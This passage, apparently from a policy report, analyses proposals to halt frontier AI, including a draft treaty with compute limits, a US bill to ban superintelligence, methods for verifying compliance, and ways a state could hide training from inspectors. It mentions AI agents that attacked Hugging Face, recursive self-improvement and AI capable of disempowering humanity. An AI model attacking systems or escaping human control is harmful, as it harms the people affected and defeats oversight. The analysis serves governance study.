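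For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to disclose its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before training began. The Technical Body could ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if the model's abilities looked worrying. It could also exempt work such as medical AI or self-driving cars, even above $10^{24}$ FLOP.

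The limit on training compute is low enough that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They instead chose a compute limit at which they thought models were still safe, with some room for error.

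The draft also controls chips, because a limit on training would be hard to enforce if anyone could train in secret. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, and a large data centre could stay where it was. Governments would update their registers every 90 days, and inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to their destination. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach the lower training limit of $10^{22}$ operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper limit of $10^{24}$.

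Companies could still run existing models in the declared facilities, provided that inspectors could tell this apart from training new ones.

### How a compute threshold ages

The draft's limits would weaken as algorithms improve, just as MAGIC's would. If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, a run of $T$ operations carried out $t$ years from now will achieve as much as a run of

$$T \times g^{t}$$

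operations today. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that $g$ has been about 3. The table compares this with a hypothetical rate of 6, which might be more realistic if AI speeds up AI research.

| | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Today's equivalent of a $10^{24}$ run in three years | $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.16 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Compute needed in three years to match a $10^{24}$ run today | $3.7 \times 10^{22}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{21}$ |
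| Time until $10^{22}$ does what $10^{24}$ does today | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

If efficiency tripled each year, a legal training run after three years would achieve as much as one with nine times DeepSeek-V3's compute would today. After a little over four years, someone with 16 unregistered H100s could match in a week a run that the treaty initially prohibits. At the faster rate, governments would have to lower the ceiling below the current monitoring threshold within three years to keep it as effective as it was at the start.

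Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary compute by a factor of about seven. Ordinary progress would take nearly two years to achieve the same reduction. The Technical Body might learn of the next such invention too late to adjust its limits.

Lowering the ceiling repeatedly would eventually bring household computers under inspection. Scher and colleagues consider that both impractical and wrong, so they try to reduce $g$ by restricting research. If the restrictions held progress to 20% a year, it would be about 25 years before $10^{22}$ operations could do what $10^{24}$ do today. A halt meant to last for decades therefore requires research on AI efficiency to nearly stop.

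### The cost to scientific freedom

The draft would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered groups of chips, and on making AI chips cheaper or more powerful. The Technical Body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to forbid. Members could not fund, publish or teach forbidden research, so a professor could break the law by explaining a more efficient training method to students.

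To enforce the treaty, each government would penalise violations, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a small group working on an unconventional approach might need only ordinary computers.

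The closest American precedent for a ban on publishing algorithms is the law on nuclear secrets, under which some information is classified from the moment anyone thinks of it. US courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Restricting algorithms in this way would affect a much larger field and would probably revive the dispute.

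Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they would not restrict research on specific applications such as drug discovery. The boundary is hard to draw, though, because a technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. The summary of Scher's 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that benign AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work.

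The restrictions could also hamper the research that is supposed to end the ban. Alignment researchers would have to work with existing models and small new ones unless they obtained an exemption. If the hardest problems appear only in more capable systems, as Scher and colleagues expect, researchers might be unable to study those problems safely or at all.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, and introduced it in the US Congress on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), cited the July attack and said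 AI companies had promised to stop if their systems became unsafe but had done little to keep that promise.

The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. The department would monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

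The MIRI team estimates that a ban in the United States alone would delay superintelligence by about six months. The bill therefore directs the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. It does not itself set up anything like the draft's registers or joint council.

The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies supported it. The day before its sponsors introduced it, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence". He appears to have meant AI in general, since he was also ordering officials to replace the word "artificial" with "super". Even so, his speech makes it hard to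 imagine his administration negotiating a ban.

### Whether a ban has a clear object

Sanders and Casar have defined the AI they want to ban in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, is narrower and covers AI that exceeds humans across most domains. Both definitions also include systems capable of disempowering humanity.

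A prosecutor could argue that some existing models already match people across a broad range of tasks. The later wording makes that argument harder, but it still covers systems well short of superintelligence in the usual sense. Under either version, a developer can't determine before training whether the finished model will be illegal. That is a serious defect when a 20-year sentence is at stake, although the proposed department could reduce it by writing precise rules.

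The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could test for that safely, the draft presumes, without requiring a test, that an unauthorised training run above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. The consultants of 1946 took the same approach when they proposed that merely running certain atomic plants should count as a violation.

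The compute limit gives inspectors something they can measure, which largely resolves the objection that a ban has no clear object. But the limit is only loosely related to the danger. A $10^{24}$ FLOP training run might produce a harmless weather model, while a cleverly designed run below the limit might produce something dangerous. Exemptions and the list of approved techniques help with both problems, but they give officials a great deal of discretion.

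### Lost benefits

Scher and colleagues accept that the world would go without some useful AI and that industry and financial markets would suffer. People could still use existing models, and developers could still build specialised ones. The loss would be greatest in fields where progress depends on more capable general systems. A patient who might have benefited from such a system in five years could wait decades for it.

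A delay is worthwhile only if the risk is large enough and the delay makes the eventual outcome safer. Scher and colleagues say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they prefer to plan for a long pause because world leaders could shorten it. Someone who thinks alignment requires experience with more advanced models would expect less from the extra time.

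Scher and colleagues also reject two less demanding alternatives. One is to build better defences and adapt, as writers for the Knight First Amendment Institute recommend. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may remain much cheaper than defending against them. The other is to have AI do the alignment research during a short pause. They object that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to rely on.

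The promise that people could keep using existing models may already be out of date. In 2025 Scher and colleagues considered this use fairly safe, because existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that once models could substantially automate AI research, governments would need to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has begun, inspectors would have to monitor what the newest models are doing, or governments would have to withdraw them. A treaty adopted now would then be more intrusive, or give up more of AI's benefits, than the one they drafted.

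### Cheating

Many people who might support a ban fear that only honest countries would obey it. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. It also quotes Amodei as wanting to attempt a joint slowdown, though he has since argued for pacing rather than a pause.

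The draft relies on several ways of detecting violations. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, most of them made by a handful of companies. China and the United States would each keep using their own spies and satellites, and would receive everything the Technical Body learned. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad, which might matter a great deal if staff on a secret project feared what they were building.

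A cheat could still break the treaty with a cluster that intelligence services might not find. Scher and colleagues think these services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect one with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. On their assumptions about chip performance, 1,000 H100s would reach the prohibited $10^{24}$ operations in about 12 days, and 100 would need about four months.

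A small secret project that violated the treaty would still be far from superintelligence, since none of the models that developers had trained above $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025 was superintelligent. That margin shrinks as algorithms improve, which is another reason the treaty depends so heavily on its research restrictions.

The draft also weakens surprise inspections by requiring the Executive Council to approve them by consensus. A member would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of approval, but China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto over punishments, whereas this draft would allow a veto even over investigations. A refusal would at least raise alarm, and negotiators could remove the problem by denying council members a vote on inspections of their own territory.

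### A ban that decays or never ends

Even if every member complied at first, the treaty might not last. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders could come to fear a secret project elsewhere so much that they would rather abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its AI chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It is hard to see how anyone would make China or the United States do this. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

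The surviving chips also speed up *breakout*, in which a country leaves or secretly breaks the agreement and reaches the forbidden capability before others can respond. Destroying the chips and the factories might increase the time this takes to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would deprive people of AI that is safe to use. As a compromise, they mention kill switches that could let China and the United States disable each other's clusters.

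Other critics fear that the ban would never end. The treaty would have unlimited duration, and its articles set no conditions for lifting the ban. The commentary suggests possible conditions, including years of demonstrated success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Since any amendment needs the consent of both China and the United States, either could keep the ban in place, and a country that expected to lose a renewed race would have a motive to do so. The Sanders-Casar ban has no planned end, although a later Congress could repeal it.

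A long ban would also give governments permanent powers to track chips and watch researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarian leaders could abuse these powers, but argue that having no ban would be worse because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is far away or impossible, the surveillance would create a risk of abuse with little benefit.

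### Outsiders and the use of force

The treaty would cut countries that stayed out off from the chip trade, though they might still rent monitored chips in member states. If that failed to stop a dangerous project, the draft would allow members to take "Protective Actions", including sabotage by hackers, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Members could take the same measures against other members that cheated and countries that withdrew.

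The draft limits such attacks. Except in an emergency, members would try sanctions and diplomacy first. An attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It would also have to avoid harming civilians where practicable, and could not seize territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack. Abecassis compares the arrangement to a defensive military coalition of former rivals who face a common threat.

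A non-member would have made no such promise and might have nuclear weapons. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack. Governments have long disagreed about how far it allows them to strike first. A single member could also attack on its own judgement of the evidence, and the Executive Council would review the attack only afterwards. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block any finding against itself.

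Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force to stop programmes they consider intolerable, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Stating the rules in advance could discourage violations and make an attack easier to recognise as limited. Such rules are a better basis for deterrence than MAIM, since an undeclared chip cluster is easier to identify than the moment when AI research is fully automated. But under the draft, governments would still have to risk war over a machine that does not yet exist, and a government that doubted the danger would have little reason to accept that risk.

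## How compliance could be checked

Attacking a suspected cheat without good evidence is reckless, and much milder agreements need evidence too. In the illustrative game, when the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a state should hold back only if it is at least 43% sure that its rival will do the same. Promises alone are unlikely to make China and the United States that sure of each other. *Verification* means checking, without relying on trust, that a party keeps an agreement.

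Most proposals start with compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that outsiders can measure compute and that only a few companies have much of it. Inspectors would have to establish where the AI chips are, what they are being used for, and whether anyone has undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposed agreements by these tasks. It finds that the proposals concentrate on supervising chips that inspectors already know about, and pay less attention to tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first with the hidden chips.

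*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) combines six layers of checks because no single method covers everything. Some layers rely on features inside the chips, some on devices outside them, and some on people. Two independent checks that each catch half of all violations will together catch three quarters, but the second adds nothing if the same trick defeats both.

### Following chips from the factory

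New chips are the easiest to track because there are few places to watch. Factories would report every AI chip they made, and inspectors would follow each one through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three plants support the process used for most AI chips. Three companies make the specialised memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the circuits.

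*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also proposes that governments watch for new chip factories and restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The machines are easier to control than the chips because, as *AI breakout time* notes, investigators can trace a $400 million purchase much more easily than a $40,000 one.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to keep working even if governments lower the limits on training, because inspectors follow each chip individually. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few plants that make the chips. The companies would have to reveal their output and customers, but nothing about how anyone trains a model. Most of the work is ordinary industrial inspection, so governments could start soon.

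The weak point is the chips that companies have already sold. According to Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, there are about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch had identified the buildings that house just 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

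Governments could do better than Epoch because they can demand records. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that AI chips leave a paper trail "a mile long", since a business that hides them from the tax authorities loses large deductions. This is a good reason to expect companies to declare their chips honestly, but a government that wants a secret stockpile can falsify its own records.

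Even a census that located 99% of the world's AI chips might not be good enough, because it would miss about 200,000, enough for twenty secret clusters of 10,000. IAEA inspectors have the same difficulty with plutonium. With chips, the problem shrinks over time, because an AI chip typically lasts only a few years and its replacement would come from a monitored factory.

A chip's response time could also help to show where it is. If it answers a coded message within a few milliseconds, it cannot be on another continent, since no signal travels faster than light. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists location checks among the measures the United States could introduce in about a year. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest checking whether buyers and cloud customers are legitimate and whether they use the chips for prohibited purposes. They designed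 the measures for export controls but think the measures could also support an international agreement.

A location check would reveal that a chip had left the country or stopped responding, but not which building it was in or what it was computing. Fudan University describes bills introduced in both houses of the US Congress in May 2025 that would require location checks on controlled chips to prevent their diversion, so China might find it hard to regard the same feature as a neutral inspection tool.

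### Satellites and electricity

Inspectors who do not know where chips are can look for the data centres that house them. Data centres use a lot of electricity, and their distinctive cooling equipment shows up in satellite photographs. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips would need about one megawatt, which would not stand out at a factory. Records from power companies also help, unless the site generates its own electricity or the cheating government controls the power company.

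Satellites are ready to use now, and they expose few new secrets because governments already photograph each other's territory without permission. Their main limitations are that they can miss small sites and that photographs can't show whether the chips in a data centre are running models for customers or training a prohibited one.

### Inspectors in the building

A government can send inspectors to find out what the chips are doing. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work alongside the staff of AI laboratories and data centres. They could question employees, examine the hardware, and get read-only access to code, messages and records of compute use. They would resemble embedded evaluators, the independent assessors that some companies have promised to admit, except that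 some would report to a rival government.

Such inspectors could discover things that instruments can't measure, such as what a research team is planning. An unapproved training run would be very hard to hide from them, because it would use a large share of the chips and many employees would know about it. But the inspectors would need to be experts, and even experts can be overwhelmed by the amount of material, as the investigators of the July 2026 attack were.

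The method needs no new technology, so the claim that it is ready whenever politicians are is fair on engineering grounds. The political difficulty comes mostly from the secrets it exposes. An inspector who reads a laboratory's code learns its most efficient training methods, which a government would need for a quick breakout. If an agreement made both sides equally good at building superintelligence, each could become more afraid of the other.

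*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort for states that cannot agree on how to monitor working AI chips. They would disconnect the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the hardware has no power. The inspections would reveal almost nothing else, and a shutdown is hard to fake. But the chips' owners would lose everything they earn by running existing models, which would make restraint far more expensive.

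### Network taps and re-running the work

Engineers are trying to build a check that reveals less than a human inspection would. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one such system.

1. A tap on the network cables copies the data going into and out of a group of chips.
2. The operator commits to a record of the work by handing over a *hash*, a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered the record later.
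3. Inspectors pick some of the records at random.
4. Computers in a sealed room, with no connection to the outside, repeat the chosen work and compare the results with the record.
5. Only an answer in a format agreed in advance, such as "match" or "no match", leaves the room.

The paper *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes the same design, which repeats the calculations on separate equipment and cross-checks them. The two governments therefore don't have to trust each other's chips, only some analogue components that are simple enough to inspect.

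Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction $f$ of the records is false and inspectors re-run $n$ of them, the chance that they find at least one false record is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 1% of the records are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false record. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 records to get back to 95%. Hiding a large training run would require falsifying many records, so sampling is well suited to detecting the violations that matter most.

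Traffic between chips can also help show whether they are being used for training. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that in conventional training, every chip has to share its results with the others before the next step can begin. Chips answering separate users' questions exchange much less data. A treaty could therefore limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, which would slow training far more than ordinary use.

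Taps and re-runs cover only the work that passes through the taps. A chip might do something else between its declared jobs, so Baker and colleagues also consider sensors that use physical signals, such as power use, to estimate how much computing has taken place. If the sensors show more computing than the records account for, the operator has to explain the difference. Re-running the same calculation can also give a slightly different result, because chips round numbers and do not always add them in the same order. Inspectors therefore have to allow some mismatch, but not so much that a false record passes.

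Amodo, a hardware engineering company that works on these tools, says that the model weights, the training data and the customers' data can all remain confidential. That is true of what leaves the sealed room, but the computers inside need a copy of the model to repeat the work, which would make the room a prime target for spies.

Verification technology is at an early stage. Amodo is building a pilot system on one rack of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted equipment to racks of H100s so that a government-funded team can try to defeat it, and the team publishes its results even when they are unfavourable. Both projects are small compared with a frontier data centre, which has more than 100,000 chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, nevertheless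 concluded that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The Institute for Progress wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the tools together.

### Security features on the chips

Chips could also enforce the rules themselves, for example through *offline licensing*, in which a chip stops working unless its owner has an unused licence from a regulator. This could work even on a hidden cluster, whose chips would stop when their licences ran out. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that some existing chips could support offline licensing within a year through an update to their *firmware*, the basic software that controls a device. Nvidia's H100 appears to have the necessary security features. Somebody with expensive equipment might be able to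 disable the mechanism, though probably not reliably on thousands of chips. Chips hidden before the update would also lack it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious idea, known as flexHEG. ARIA, a British research agency, commissioned the study. Each AI chip would have a small *guarantee processor* beside it, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. In one design, data has to pass through the guarantee processor on its way to other chips, and the processor blocks anything that breaks the agreed rules. For example, it might stop a training run that reached a certain size. The system is flexible because governments could agree on new rules later without replacing the hardware.

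Because the check takes place next to the chip, inspectors would not need to see the model or the data. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider both adding the equipment to existing hardware, which would be quicker, and building it into future chips, which would be more secure. Either would take considerable engineering, so flexHEGs would suit an agreement several years away better than one next year.

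On-chip features reduce one danger but create another. Whoever controls the licences or the rules could shut down another country's data centres, and whoever designs the processor could hide a back door in it. China would have good reason to refuse American chips that Washington could switch off. The parties could require both governments to sign every change and let both examine the design, but either could then refuse to renew the other's licences during an unrelated quarrel.

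### Whistleblowers

All of the technical methods have trouble with a site that nobody has found. But a single employee can reveal a secret cluster of any size and explain its purpose, which satellite images could not show. Baker and colleagues therefore include whistleblower programmes among the layers that rely on people.

Whistleblowers are already an available way to check compliance, but nobody can arrange for one to come forward. A small, loyal team may never produce any, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Whistleblowers would also face very different risks in different countries. An American engineer who reported a violation might lose a job and go to court, while a Chinese engineer might go to prison. A scheme with the same rules for both countries could therefore produce much more information about the United States.

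Some whistleblower reports will be mistaken or malicious, and even an honest employee may reveal trade secrets or military plans unrelated to the agreement. A confidential channel to the inspectors would limit the damage more than a leak to the press.

### How long a secret training run could stay secret

Suppose a government hides 10,000 chips and wants to train a model with $10^{26}$ operations, a hundred times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. Each chip does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. That is about 40% of an H100's maximum speed, because chips spend part of a training run waiting for data. The run then takes

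$$\frac{10^{26}}{10{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}$$

or about 290 days. If all the methods together have a 10% chance of exposing the site in any one month, then over these nine and a half months the chance of exposure is

$$1 - 0.9^{9.5} \approx 63\%$$

A government would finish sooner if it used more chips or waited for better algorithms. The table assumes that training efficiency triples each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use, and keeps the monthly chance of detection at 10%. Its last column shows how large the loss from being caught must be, relative to the gain from succeeding, to make complying the better choice. If the gain is $G$, the loss is $L$, and the chance of detection is $d$, the government is better off complying when $dL > (1-d)G$.

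| Hidden chips | Start of the run | Days needed | Chance of detection | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | When the agreement begins | 289 | 63% | 0.6 times the gain |
| 40,000 | When the agreement begins | 72 | 22% | 3.5 times the gain |
| 10,000 | One year later | 96 | 28% | 2.5 times the gain |
| 10,000 | Two years later | 32 | 11% | 8.5 times the gain |
| 40,000 | One year later | 24 | 8% | 11.5 times the gain |

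At first, a penalty smaller than the prize is enough to deter a violation. Two years later, the penalty has to be more than eight times the prize. If the prize is dominance over every other country, no economic sanction could be that large, and the threat would have to be something like war.

The figures for 40,000 chips are too pessimistic, because a site that uses 40 megawatts is easier to find than one that uses 10. To keep the overall chance of finding it at 63%, inspectors would have to raise their monthly chance from 10% to 34%, which may be realistic for a site that satellites can easily detect. Better algorithms are harder to deal with. After two years of improvements, the government could use only about 1,100 chips over the full 289 days, too few for satellites to find reliably. The monthly chance of detection would then probably fall below 10%.

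False alarms weaken deterrence too. Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary industrial buildings, and each has a 0.1% chance per month of looking like a secret data centre. Inspectors would get one false alarm a month on average. If a hidden site exists, they would get a true alarm only about once every ten months. Since most alarms would be false, a sensible government would respond to one by demanding an inspection, and the cheat could continue training until the inspection took place.

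*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an agreement lasts only while each country can still respond in time to a secret advance by the other. It adds that compute keeps growing even when everybody complies, so a secret advance would reach the frozen frontier sooner, even if the capability gap between the countries stayed the same. The paper suggests that cheaper monitoring and faster responses could prolong cooperation, as could making sure that new data centres are useless for training.

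### A hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, published a working paper that proposed a "hardwired" pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make *inference-only* chips, which can run existing models but are not practically useful for training new ones. Holliday told Nautilus that the pause might last ten years. People could keep using AI in the meantime, and the stock of hardware that could be used to violate the agreement would shrink as old chips wore out.

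*Inference* means running a finished model. Data passes through the model in one direction, and the weights stay the same. Training also works backwards from each error to find how every weight contributed to it, then changes the weights and shares the changes among all the chips. Chip designers can restrict the operations that training requires. Holliday says they could also make the chips run only approved models that had passed safety tests.

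The economics of chips favour some specialisation anyway. Yuan and Long (2026) explain in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that generating text takes a lot of memory and little arithmetic, so it leaves the arithmetic units of a standard AI chip more than 90% idle. A chip with more memory and less arithmetic capacity could therefore be cheaper to use for inference and worse at training.

The most restrictive design builds one model's weights into the chip's wiring, where no software can change them. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by researchers in China, proposes such a chip to save energy. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen say that chips made for a single model already exist. Few customers want them because new models replace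 old ones quickly, but a pause would remove this disadvantage.

A chip sold for inference may still be able to train models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that some current inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, could probably be converted to training without much effort. Manufacturers would have to design future chips to be bad at training, and well-funded engineers would try to get around those limits. Scher and Thiergart rated this approach as moderately feasible and estimated that it would take one to four years.

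#### The chips already in use

Inference-only chips would take time to produce in large numbers, and until then the world would depend on the chips it already has. Governments would have to find and register the vast majority of these existing chips, check that nobody was using them for training, and phase them out as replacements arrived. Some of the existing chips could go to internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would use them for declared projects that others could examine.

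The plan therefore needs network taps, re-runs and a census most in its first years, when those tools will be least mature. Fithian acknowledges that they are still under development but argues that a violation would have to be enormous. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and that China as a whole has less hardware than OpenAI.

This argument is strong at the beginning of a pause. A government with 10,000 hidden chips of the same kind would need 40 to 60 months to repeat Astra's training. If the chance of detection were 10% each month, it would have less than a 2% chance of finishing undetected. If it did finish, it would only have caught up with a model from 2026.

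#### A few suppliers

The hardwired pause relies on something that few countries can supply, as the 1946 plan did with uranium. ASML is the only source of the most advanced lithography machines, each of which takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship. ASML depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz come from a small number of places. Fithian says that China has come closer than any other country to building the whole supply chain at home, but still has only the second-best type of lithography machine and imports other components.

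A handful of governments could therefore control the supply of new chips. They could slow a superpower that refused to take part, but Fithian thinks imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than reaching an agreement with it. The working paper considers only the case in which China and the United States both want to pause if each can verify the other's compliance. In that case, the concentration of suppliers would protect the agreement from third parties and make secret factories unlikely, but it would not persuade either government to sign. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part, though he expects a crippling cyberattack could change politicians' minds quickly.

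The bottleneck could also move within ten years. If China expected the pause to collapse, it would have good reason to spend the decade developing its own lithography machines for permitted chips, which it could later use to make forbidden ones.

#### Objections

Better algorithms are the greatest threat to a pause of this length. If efficiency kept tripling each year, a developer would need about 59,000 times less compute after ten years. Fithian estimates that training Astra took roughly 500,000 chip-months, so an equivalent training run would then take eight or nine. If efficiency improved by only 20% a year, it would still take about 80,000 chip-months. The actual rate would probably fall between these two, since researchers would have far less hardware for experiments. The Mint article accepts that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Limits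 on hardware could sustain the pause for a decade only if something also slowed the research.

A pause on training barely restricts the use of AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were models that had already been trained, and inference-only chips could run similar ones unless the chips accepted only approved models. Holliday argues that the chips would prevent both humans and AI systems from achieving recursive self-improvement by training new models. But AI systems running on those chips could still do AI research, and might find algorithms efficient enough to make a small stock of hidden chips dangerous.

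Wiring a model into a chip would also preserve its faults. If testers discovered a serious flaw two years later, the owner could not load a corrected model, as on an ordinary chip, and would have to replace the hardware or rely on filters around it. The companies whose models were in use when the pause began would have no new competitors at the frontier. The Mint article warns that they could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

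Fithian, Holliday and Eichengreen add that leaders may lack the patience to keep cooperating. They hope that governments will see themselves as playing a *repeated game*, in which one that cheats gains once and then loses the benefits of cooperation in every later round. This reasoning is sound for most treaties but weaker here, because a government that expects superintelligence to give it permanent dominance may not expect any later rounds.

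### What inspectors would still miss

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that AI progress depends on algorithms and data as well as compute, and that a lasting halt would have to restrict all three so that progress in one did not make up for limits on another. An inventory of chips would not reveal work on algorithms, because a researcher can work out a better training method on paper. Inspectors could question and track researchers, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes, and a sudden silence from a prominent group might be a useful clue. These measures don't show that a person has stopped thinking about a problem, and measures that came closer to showing it would be less acceptable in a free country.

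Small training runs also cannot be checked. The Mint article concedes that it may be impossible to detect a small model being trained on a single computer. This hardly matters while dangerous models need tens of thousands of chips, but it would matter a great deal if they ever needed only a few dozen or could run on gaming graphics cards. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer hardware out of their analysis, and no proposal has a good way to monitor it.

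The remaining gap, the difficulty of telling training from inference, may matter sooner. Much recent progress comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the successful ones. The attempts are inference, and can use most of the computing. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* warns that such training can resemble ordinary use closely enough for existing checks to miss it. An agreement that permits inference but forbids training depends on this distinction, and engineers have not yet shown that they can make it reliably at the scale of a frontier data centre.

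## A negotiated slowdown: AI 2040's Plan A

Good verification would let China and the United States enforce many kinds of agreement, but they would still have to choose one. A prohibition would stop development, perhaps for decades. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the two governments instead slow development and reach superintelligence around 2040. In the group's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if they don't intervene.

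Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors published AI 2040 in July 2026. They describe Plan A, its main storyline, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* notes that they also sketch alternatives, such as a Plan B in which the United States sabotages China. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that Plan A assumes America makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it would benefit.

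### The steps of the plan

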